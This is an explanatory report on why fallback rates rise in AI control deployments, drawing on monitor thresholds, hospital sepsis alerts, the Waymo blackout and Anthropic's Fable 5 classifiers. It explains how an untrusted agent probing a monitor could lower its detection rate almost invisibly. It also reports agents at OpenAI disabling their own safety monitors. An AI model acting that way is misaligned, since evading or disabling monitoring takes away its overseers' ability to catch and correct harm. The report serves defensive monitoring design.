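# Explaining rising defer-to-trusted and resampling rates in AI control deployments

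## What a fallback rate measures and why it can rise

AI control means deploying an AI agent with safeguards that are meant to work even if the agent deliberately misbehaves. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) compares Google DeepMind's version to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but stays ready to brake.

An agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools to take one action after another, such as editing a file, running a command or sending a request. In AI control, the untrusted model does this work. It is capable but might misbehave on purpose. The trusted model is a weaker one that its operator judges unlikely to misbehave on purpose, though it may still make many mistakes.

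A monitor, which may be the trusted model or a simpler classifier, gives each action a suspicion score. The operator sets a threshold, and any action that scores at or above it triggers a fallback. In deferral (also "defer to trusted"), the trusted model takes the flagged step instead of the untrusted model. In resampling, the system draws one or more further outputs from the untrusted model in the same context.

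The fallback rate is the share of actions, requests or sessions that trigger a fallback. A reported rate should include its unit, because the same system can have very different rates in different units. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector of information leaks by AI agents. The detector nominally flags 5% of calls. If flags were independent, about 69% of episodes (complete runs of a task) would contain at least one. The measured share was 59%, because flags cluster in the same episodes.

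A rate per session also depends on how long sessions are. Suppose a monitor flags 0.4% of actions, independently of one another. A session of 20 actions then has about an 8% chance of at least one flag, and a session of 60 actions about 21%. If an organisation gives its agents longer jobs, its per-session rate could more than double while the rate per action stays the same.

### The formula

Some actions are harmful and the rest are harmless, and the monitor flags some of each. Let p be the share of actions that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful actions that it flags. If every flag sets off a fallback, then:

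fallback rate = (1 − p) × false positive rate + p × detection rate

The operator has usually chosen the false positive rate in advance. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring untrusted agents, describes the procedure. The operator decides what rate is tolerable given human reviewers' limited time, runs the monitor on harmless examples, and sets the threshold so that only that share of them scores above it. The best monitor is the one that catches the most misbehaviour at that false positive rate. The fallback rate at the start of a deployment is therefore largely the operator's choice. A later rise means that something differs from the conditions under which the operator chose it.

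The values in this example are invented. A company's coding agent takes a million actions a month, of which 100 are harmful (p = 0.01%). The monitor has a false positive rate of 0.4% and a detection rate of 83%. It therefore flags about 4,000 harmless actions and 83 harmful ones, which gives a fallback rate of 0.408% of actions. The table shows what happens when one term changes while the others stay fixed.

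| Change | Fallback rate | Harmful share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.408% | 2% |
| Ten times as many harmful actions | 0.483% | 17% |
| False positive rate doubles | 0.808% | 1% |
| Detection rate halves | 0.404% | 1% |

A tenfold rise in harmful actions adds about 18% to the number of fallbacks, which an operator could easily attribute to a busy month. Harmful actions would have to become roughly fifty times as common to double the rate on their own, but a modest change in how the monitor treats harmless work would also double it.

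Reading the flagged actions is therefore more informative than counting them. In a random sample of 100 flagged actions, the company should expect to find about 2 harmful ones at the start and about 17 after the tenfold rise, assuming its reviewers can recognise harm.

A larger share of flags can be correct on test sets, because test sets contain far more misbehaviour than a deployment is likely to. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, the best detector catches 95.4% of rogue runs and flags 5.6% of the others. When 8.1% of runs are rogue, which the paper calls a realistic base rate, about 60% of the detector's alerts are correct. At the 0.01% in the example above, about one alert in 590 would be correct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which concerns agents that fail at their tasks, reports that 97 to 99% of flags are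 correct because 87% of the runs in its test had failed. It adds that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

The same thing happens in practice when a filter is broad. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet during tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. A second review of the flagged transcripts found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. The first stage looked only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so its flag rate did not measure misbehaviour.

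Of the three terms, the detection rate is the hardest to know. An operator can estimate the false positive rate by reading flags, but harmful actions that the monitor misses leave no flag to read. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* quotes OpenAI as writing that it cannot confidently quantify how much its monitoring misses on real traffic without dedicated tests. Checking some of the unflagged traffic can partly address this. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen on for further review. In the invented example, where the monitor misses 17 harmful actions in a million, a 5% check would find about one of them on average.

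### Four explanations and two plainer ones

Each of the main explanations for a rising fallback rate acts on different terms of the formula.

**Changed work.** The agent may be meeting tasks or inputs that differ from those the operator used to tune the system (distribution shift). This mainly affects the false positive rate, which is an average over many kinds of harmless work. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. If the hard cases grew from 10% to 30% of harmless work, the overall false positive rate would rise from 14.5% to 19.9% with the same monitor and threshold. New work may also change p if it gives the agent more opportunities to do damage.

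**A widening capability gap** between the untrusted model and the trusted model or monitor can raise the fallback rate. The gap widens when a developer upgrades the untrusted model but not the monitor. A monitor that cannot follow the untrusted model's work may treat unfamiliar but harmless steps as suspicious, which raises the false positive rate. It may also fail to recognise harm, which lowers the detection rate. If both happen, the fallback rate will still rise, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. The operator would then see more fallbacks and have less protection. If the monitor instead lets through whatever it does not understand, a wider gap would lower the fallback rate.

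**A badly set threshold** can raise the fallback rate. Lowering the threshold can only increase the false positive rate and the detection rate, and raising it can only reduce them. The threshold may have been wrong from the start, the operator may have moved it, or it may have suited only the examples used to set it. A second detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had a threshold intended to catch 80% of attacks but caught 68% in the test.

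**An agent testing the monitor.** Probing means repeated attempts by an agent that reveal, deliberately or not, what the monitor lets through. Harmful attempts raise p, while harmless attempts that closely resemble harmful ones raise the false positive rate. If the agent learns from the results, the detection rate then falls. Successful probing would therefore tend to make the fallback rate rise and then decline. The decline is more dangerous than the rise, but it is very small. In the worked example, a fall in the detection rate from 83% to zero lowers the fallback rate from 0.408% to 0.400%.

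An operator should consider two further possibilities before any of these. The first is a software fault. The formula describes what the monitor does, and a fault can make the system record or act on something different. For example, the system may count every action as suspicious when the monitor fails to respond, or a logging error may count each flag twice.

Faults can also keep flags out of the logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters' blocking and the logging of flagged traffic for about 50,000 contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. Any flag rate computed from those logs would have missed any flags on this traffic. If someone had later corrected the setting, the recorded rate could have jumped without any change in what people were typing.

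The second is ordinary overeager behaviour. An agent may exceed its permissions because it has misread an instruction or is pushing too hard to finish a task. This seems to be common. Google DeepMind has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks with a prototype monitor, and Shah and Flynn report that the flagged events often came from misinterpretation or from overeagerness to achieve the user's goal, and that most did not come from adversarial intent.

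How overeager actions enter the formula depends on how the operator defines "harmful". *Back to Basics* counts a run as positive only if the agent pursued a malicious side task, so flagging an agent that deletes the wrong folder in haste is a false positive. An operator who cares about lost data, whatever the motive, would count the same deletion as harmful and include it in p. The fallback rate is the same under both definitions, but the false positive rate differs.

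Motive can be hard to establish even for a single event. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two internal coding jobs in October 2026 in which agents turned off or removed safety monitoring. OpenAI said it had not determined whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. A fallback count contains much less information than the records of those two jobs.

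### Calibration and the choice of threshold

People often describe a monitor that fires too much as "badly calibrated". This can refer to two separate problems, which have different remedies.

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies: of the actions it scores at 0.3, about 30% are harmful. Calibration is a property of the scores. The threshold is a decision about what to do with them, and it depends on what mistakes cost. (Some papers, *Back to Basics* among them, also speak of "calibrating" a threshold, by which they mean placing it so as to give a chosen false positive rate.)

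Research on "learning to defer", where a model hands difficult cases to a person or another model, separates the two. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer first and applies a threshold afterwards, so an operator can change the deferral rate without retraining. It starts from Chow's rule, which states that a model should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c, the cost of calling on the expert.

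The rule carries over to AI control with some simplification. Suppose a harmful action would do H in damage, having the trusted model take the step loses c through slower or poorer work, and the trusted model's step is always harmless. If the suspicion score s is calibrated, the expected harm from letting the action through is s × H. Falling back is worthwhile when s × H is at least c, so the threshold should be c ÷ H. If H is a thousand times c, the threshold should be 0.001. An operator who gives the agent access to more valuable systems has good reason to lower the threshold, which will raise the fallback rate by design. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI made its first screen similarly sensitive to catch as many possible risks as it can, and accepts some false alarms.

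A monitor's scores can become miscalibrated without changing the false positive rate at its threshold. Suppose developers calibrate a monitor on a test set in which half the actions are harmful. An action scored at 0.3 then has odds of 3 to 7 of being harmful. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful in deployment, and harmful and harmless actions each look the same as they did in the test, those odds shrink about ten-thousandfold. The score of 0.3 now greatly overstates the probability of harm, which is about 1 in 23,000. But the monitor still ranks actions in the same order, and a threshold set to give a false positive rate of 0.4% still gives 0.4%.

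If the developers then correct the scores by rescaling them to match the deployment but leave the threshold unchanged, the fallback rate will drop sharply, even though neither the agent nor its work has changed. To avoid this, they also have to adjust the threshold. A distribution shift is harder to fix because it can change the order in which the monitor ranks actions, and no single threshold can restore that order. Soen and colleagues note that simple score-based rules can fail under distribution shift.

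### What developers have published

Deployments of this kind exist. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase, and that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Google DeepMind treats its internal agents as potentially misaligned.

However, no developer appears to have published a fallback rate over time for a deployment that treats its own model as untrusted. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a Spanish-language comparison of what the three companies had disclosed by 30 October 2026, contains no such series. Much of the monitoring it describes happens after the agent has acted and leads to an alert or a later review. The nearest public equivalent to a fallback rate is therefore a flag rate, and few of those are public.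 The metrics Shah and Flynn list are coverage (the fraction of traffic monitored), recall (the detection rate) and time to response.

A published series would also need a lot of explanation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* cautions that measurements from its internal monitoring depend on the workloads models encounter and the failures monitors can detect, and that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. Anthropic reviews some of its internal traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, so the number of flags there would change if the sampling did. The information given to the monitor can make an even larger difference. Diario TI reports that in one incident at Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when given one view of the record and about 50% when given another.

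The evidence on rising rates has to come from partly comparable systems in which a fallback or alert rate changed and somebody could examine the cause. Some of these systems have no untrusted model and instead monitor users' requests or patients' conditions. The formula still applies to them, with "harmful" replaced by whatever the alarm is meant to catch. They can show how a change in the work or the threshold affects a rate, but not how a model would behave if it were trying to get past its monitor, because a patient's condition does not adapt to the alarm.

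## When the work changes: hospital alerts in 2020 and robotaxis in a blackout

The Epic Sepsis Model is software that many US hospitals use to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused these alerts because nurses said there were too many.

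Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the number of alerts had risen. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, and aligned the records to the week of the first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

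The threshold stayed at 6, so a change of threshold cannot explain a rise in alerts. Because of the daily limit, dividing a day's alerts by the number of patients gives the share of patients who triggered an alert that day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
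| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Wong and colleagues compare two weeks, one three weeks before the first case and the other three weeks after it. From the earlier week to the later one, the number of patients fell by 35%, the number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled.

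### Fewer patients and sicker patients

Hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues give both changes as explanations for the higher share. Their figures also limit how much of the increase the cancellations alone could explain.

If none of the 3,525 "missing" patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, a share of 14.4%. Departures alone could therefore have added at most 5.0 of the 11.2 percentage points. The other 6.2 points correspond to 410 extra alerts a day. If the software did not change, those alerts came from new patients or from patients who had become sicker. If some of the missing patients would have triggered alerts, departures explain less than 5.0 points, and new or sicker patients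 explain more than 6.2.

These limits depend on removing the departing patients first. If the 410 alerts were added first, they would account for 4.0 points and the departures for 7.1. This dependence on order is a problem for any calculation that combines several causes.

The weekly figures help separate the two changes in time. In the first week after the first case, the number of patients fell by 1,237 and the number of alerts by 10. The share still rose, from 9.4% to 10.6%, because there were fewer patients without alerts. Between the second and third weeks, the number of patients barely changed, but there were 321 more alerts a day. By then the hospitals were treating a different mix of illness.

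The study cannot show whether the extra alerts were mistakes, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. The share of patients with sepsis, which is p here, may have risen. COVID-19 may also have made patients without sepsis look as if they had it, which would raise the false positive rate. Wong and colleagues add that even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis.

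The operator of an AI agent could see the same pattern. If a company moves its simplest coding tasks to a cheaper tool, the agent keeps the difficult ones and its fallback rate rises even though the number of fallbacks does not. Reporting the count beside the rate would show this. If the count has also risen, the operator has to look for changes in the remaining work, the agent or the monitor.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

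The hospitals' alert threshold simply stayed the same while the work changed, but a fixed rule helped cause the robotaxis' problems during the San Francisco blackout on 20 December 2025.

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. These requests are a kind of fallback, since the car passes an uncertain decision to somebody else.

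Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests to its remote workers. The workers fell behind, and some cars stood still while waiting.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 PM requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself.

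City records confirm that the delays were serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters on their way to the substation met a Waymo car blocking traffic at about 2:20 PM, well before the surge in Waymo's timeline.

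Waymo has not published the number of requests, so nobody outside the company can calculate the fallback rate. This is common in the industry. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often remote workers intervene. The city's figures fit Waymo's explanation, but they record blocked streets and phone calls rather than requests from cars.

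By Waymo's account, the outage put dark signals in front of hundreds of cars at once, and the confirmation rule led the cars to send requests at many of them. Waymo had adopted the rule as a precaution in its early deployment and says it worked in smaller outages. The fleet had since grown, and Fortune reports that Waymo was on course for more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times the previous year's total. A less cautious rule would have produced fewer requests in the same blackout, and Waymo's rule would have caused little trouble on a normal day, so neither the blackout nor the rule alone explains the surge.

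Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and argued that it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. The timing supports this criticism, since Waymo stopped the service almost an hour after the surge began, and the city received most of its reports after the suspension, between 6 PM and 8 PM. Stopping a fleet takes time, so the decision has to come before the backlog is large. Koopman also argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake.

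Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described a new system for prioritizing operational problems but declined to say when it would have more capacity.

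Marking an area relaxes a cautious rule only there, and it suits a blackout because a car cannot cause a blackout in order to avoid being checked. An operator of an untrusted AI agent would need to make sure the agent could not create the conditions that relax its own checks.

### Overload when requests arrive together

A fallback can have enough capacity for a whole day's requests and still fail within minutes. In a hypothetical example, a fleet sends an average of 10 requests a minute, each request takes a remote worker one minute, and 14 workers are on duty. They can handle 14 requests a minute, 40% more than average demand.

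*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a standard queueing formula for this kind of problem. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that answer times vary randomly around the average. With these numbers, it gives an average wait of less than three seconds.

Now suppose a blackout causes 240 extra requests within 20 minutes:

- The fleet sends 440 requests in that time (200 ordinary ones and 240 extra).
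- The workers answer 280, which leaves 160 waiting.
- The last car in the queue waits more than 11 minutes.
- When the surge ends, the workers have only four requests a minute of spare capacity, so they need another 40 minutes to clear the queue.

The blackout increased requests over a ten-hour day by only 4%, from 6,000 to 6,240. If the extra requests had arrived evenly through the day, the average wait would have stayed under four seconds. A daily fallback rate would therefore barely show the overload. An operator also needs the highest rate over a few minutes and the length of the queue.

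*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies remote support centres for driverless cars when requests arrive in large batches. It bases the number of staff on the probability that demand will exceed capacity, which is a better guide than average demand when one event can affect many vehicles.

Real queues can deteriorate faster than the example suggests, because waiting cars can create new problems. Pictures of the San Francisco blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays spiral, but calls this speculation. Waymo's backup channel, a hotline for first responders, also failed. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of the two and a half hours on hold. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests, so the hotline was not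 an independent backup.

Operators of AI agents should expect requests to arrive together too. Many copies of an agent may run on the same model and tend to react alike. If a shared login service fails, hundreds of them could try unusual workarounds within a few minutes, and a monitor could flag most of those actions. The operator then has to choose between holding the unreviewed actions, which stops useful work, and letting them through, which removes the protection against harmful actions when the system is behaving least normally.

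People may also start checking less without deciding to. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people reviewing AI output, finds that congestion makes reviewers more selective about what they check, because each minute of review delays everything else in the queue. A harmful action could then trigger a fallback and still receive little attention.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer in advance. When demand exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This is close to Koopman's advice to Waymo, and it means nobody has to make the decision for the first time during an emergency.

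### Detecting a shift without labels

An operator usually learns that the fallback rate has risen long before anyone has established which flagged actions were harmful. The operator can test whether the work has changed without waiting for those answers.

The operator can compare recent tasks with a reference set from a period when the system worked well. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does this for a language model that makes decisions. It converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measures the distance to the most similar inputs in the reference set. It also checks whether the mix of the model's predicted answers has changed over the last 50 cases. It uses simulations to set the alarm levels so that at most 5% of unchanged streams trigger a false alarm.

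For an AI agent, the comparison should use material the agent did not write, such as users' requests and the files they supply. Otherwise a change in the agent's behaviour could look like a change in its work. If the inputs resemble the reference set but the fallback rate has risen, a change in the work is a less likely explanation.

A difference in recorded inputs may still come from a technical fault. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening may have fallen because customers lost interest, or because a database error replaced some of their activity with zeros. The data can look the same in both cases, but only lost interest makes cancellations more likely.

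Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without new labels. A method based on the assumption that customers had really changed was off by 0.01 when they had and by 0.16 when the database had failed. A method based on the assumption of a recording fault was off by 0.05 when there was one and by 0.41 when customers had changed. An operator should therefore check the logging and data pipeline before deciding what a shift means.

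As with the hard cases in the previous section, a new mix of work can raise the overall flag rate even if the rate for each type of task stays the same. An operator can calculate by how much. Suppose a monitor flags 0.2% of an agent's actions on routine code edits and 2% on server configuration. If configuration grows from 10% to 30% of the work, the overall rate rises from 0.38% to 0.74%. If the observed rate is 1%, the new mix explains only part of the increase, and the operator should compare flag rates within each task type to find what else has changed.

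The categories have to be narrow enough to reveal important changes. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic content, warns that a small rise in abuse aimed at people's identity may matter a great deal even if the overall mix of content has hardly changed. The same could be true if an agent starts handling passwords in a small fraction of its tasks.

Operators who check their figures repeatedly are more likely to get a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run once a day on independent data, has about a 79% chance of giving at least one in a month. Sequential tests allow continuous checking without this increase.

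One family of tests works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so a large profit is evidence of a change. The probability of reaching 100 units by luck is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

In the invented deployment from the previous section, a monitor flags about 0.4% of actions. Suppose the gambler bets that the rate has doubled to 0.8%. Each flagged action doubles the money, and each unflagged action multiplies it by 0.992 ÷ 0.996, or about 0.996. If the rate is still 0.4%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the rate has really doubled, a typical run of 1,000 actions contains eight flags and multiplies the money by about 4.7. After 3,000 such actions, the money has typically grown more than 100-fold, which takes about two hours at a million actions a month.

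The calculation assumes that actions are independent, but flags often cluster in the same session, which would cause more false alarms than the guarantee allows. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing for changes in how each observation depends on earlier ones, and lists places where a change may begin, including users' prompts, the model, its tools and the refusal policy. A simpler partial remedy is to count sessions with at least one flag instead of counting actions.

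The example also requires the operator to know what kind of change to look for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that learns this from the data. Before each new observation, the test chooses a feature that seems to distinguish recent cases from older ones, then bets that the new case will score higher on that feature than a set of reference cases. It chooses the feature using only past observations, so it cannot adjust its bet after seeing the result.

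Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three real datasets, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes. At the same false alarm level, the method detected shifts faster than tests with a fixed target, and as few as 30 reference cases were enough to control false alarms. When a language model proposed the features in plain words, the result could also suggest what had changed.

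None of these tests can establish whether a shift is harmful. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between harmless and harmful shifts with sepsis prediction. If a hospital begins to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, an alarm is unnecessary. If a new microbe makes children severely ill, the patients' ages may look normal while the model's predictions become wrong. The paper's method can distinguish these cases, but it requires data on which patients developed sepsis. For an AI agent, the equivalent data would come from people reviewing a sample of its actions.

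### Large shifts with very different fallback rates

How much a fallback rate changes depends on what triggers the fallback. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show this in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* with a model that predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon. They trained it on one site on the Columbia River, where its error rate was 7.3% on test days, then applied it unchanged to ten other river stations, where its error rate was between 33.6% and 82.8%.

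The study compared two ways of deciding when a person should review a prediction. The first, a gate that measured how far each day's data lay from the training data, sent every day at all ten stations to review. The second, Chow's rule, relied in this study on the model's own confidence. It sent 31.0% of days to review at the original site and between 8.2% and 35.6% at the new ones. Although the model had become far less reliable, a chart of the confidence-based fallback rate would have shown little or no increase at any station.

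The gate was right to warn, but a rate of 100% doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Reviewing everything had the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations, assuming reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. When Yu and colleagues fixed the share of days that people could review, the gate's system chose those days about as well as Chow's rule did. They conclude that a system in this state must be recalibrated at the site before it can run for long.

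A shift in the inputs can also make fallbacks less common. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tested a pair of image classifiers in which a small model passed an image to a larger one when its confidence was below 0.7. Deferral in AI control goes to a weaker model instead, but both depend on a score that a change in the inputs can distort.

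Mitra and colleagues gradually degraded the images with blur, snow, noise and similar effects. On a task with 10 types of image, the share of images passed to the larger model fell from 50.5% to 34–39%, and the whole system's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 80–85%. On a task with 100 types, the share fell from 78.7% to 59–62%, and accuracy from 74.4% to 51–59%. The system's answers also changed less often from one image to the next, which made it look more stable as it became less accurate.

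A monitor could fail in the same way if unfamiliar work lowers its suspicion scores. Operators should compare inputs and review some unflagged actions on a regular schedule, even when the fallback rate is steady or falling.

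## When the threshold changes: Claude Fable 5's fallbacks to a weaker model

The hospitals' alert threshold stayed the same while their patients changed, but the operator of Claude Fable 5 changed the monitor twice within two months of releasing the model, and explained why.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

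The fallback works like deferral in AI control, except that Anthropic suspects the user rather than the model. In the formula, p becomes the share of requests in which the user seeks help with something harmful. The case can show how an operator's settings change a fallback rate, but not how an untrusted agent would respond to those settings.

### Three settings in two months

At launch, the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic tuned them cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and it expected them to catch some harmless requests. It was stricter in biology and chemistry, where it made most requests fall back to the weaker model.

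Complaints came within hours. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, an Italian news article, reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology, and contrasts such complaints with the 5% figure. Both can be accurate because fallback rates can differ widely between users. If 2% of sessions belonged to biologists and 90% of those sessions fell back, they would add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate.

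According to ilSoftware.it, one safeguard initially made Fable 5 give worse answers to people who wanted help developing advanced AI models, without telling them. After criticism, Anthropic agreed to make the intervention visible. A company that counts only visible fallbacks would record a rise after such a change, even if the classifier flagged the same requests as before.

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure.

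The next change made the safeguards less strict. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained biology classifier that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment, and produced new training data from the revised rules. Everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

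The effect on the overall rate depends on what share of fallbacks concerned biology, which Anthropic did not disclose. If biology caused half of all fallbacks, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce the total by about 43%. If it caused a tenth, the total would fall by less than 9%, and extra flags on coding could easily cancel that. Without a new session rate, outsiders cannot tell whether Fable 5 fell back more or less often in August than at launch.

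The update also reached different platforms at different times. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates it to 6 August on the company's own apps and developer platform, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and other services to follow. An operator can use a staggered release as a simple experiment. If the fallback rate drops only where the new classifier is running, the classifier is the likely cause, whereas a drop everywhere at once suggests another cause.

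### A high rate by choice

Anthropic places requests on a scale from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Requests in the middle are ambiguous. For example, a request to find security vulnerabilities could come from a defender or an attacker. The classifiers block both the harmful and the ambiguous requests. They also block a band of requests that have only a small chance of being harmful, which Anthropic calls the "safety margin".

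The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes. A harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is may still fall inside the blocked band. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that many more harmless requests would trigger the classifiers and that users would find this frustrating.

A lower threshold can be reasonable under the rule from the first section, which sets the threshold at c ÷ H, where c is the loss from falling back and H is the damage from a missed harmful request. H is higher for a more capable model, and sending a flagged request to Opus instead of refusing it lowers c because the user still gets an answer.

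Suppose a refusal does 10 units of damage to the user, a weaker answer does 2, and a harmful success does 10,000. Replacing refusals with fallbacks lowers the best threshold from 0.001 to 0.0002. If the next model doubles the possible damage from a harmful success, the threshold falls to 0.0001, a tenth of the original. More harmless requests will fall back at each step, even though nobody has made an error.

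Anthropic also had to consider the downside of waiting for better safeguards, which it says would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months.

Anthropic calls a flagged harmless request inside the margin a false positive, even though the classifier has done what its developers intended. To know whether a monitor is working, an operator has to separate these intended false positives from real mistakes.

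Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged requests and find 20 harmful ones, 280 ambiguous ones, 600 inside the margin and 100 that are clearly harmless. Seventy per cent of the flagged requests were harmless or probably harmless, but only 10% were mistakes by the operator's standard. If the clearly harmless share later grows to 30%, the monitor needs attention. If only the share inside the margin grows, somebody may have widened the margin on purpose. The operator has to write down the limits of the margin beforehand, or else anyone can easily excuse a false alarm as caution.

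False positive rates also depend on what the operator has decided to block. Anthropic reports that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models. Yet Fable 5 still diverts a large fraction of ambiguous biology requests. Both can be true if flagging a legitimate virology question counts as correct because virology is a restricted topic, though a vaccine researcher would probably call that flag a false positive.

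Anthropic sets these safeguards separately for each model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology questions. Its more capable successor, Opus 5.5, has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and passes flagged requests to Opus 5. A virologist who upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would start seeing biology fallbacks while asking the same questions.

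An operator of AI agents could easily misread a rise like this. Because it would begin on the day of the upgrade, it might look as if the new model was behaving worse, or as if the monitor could no longer follow the model's work. The operator should first check whether the upgrade came with stricter settings.

### Sessions, tasks and requests

Outside testers published several figures for Fable 5 that are well above 5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected them in June 2026.

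| Measured on | Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Early use, reported by Anthropic | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | Tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
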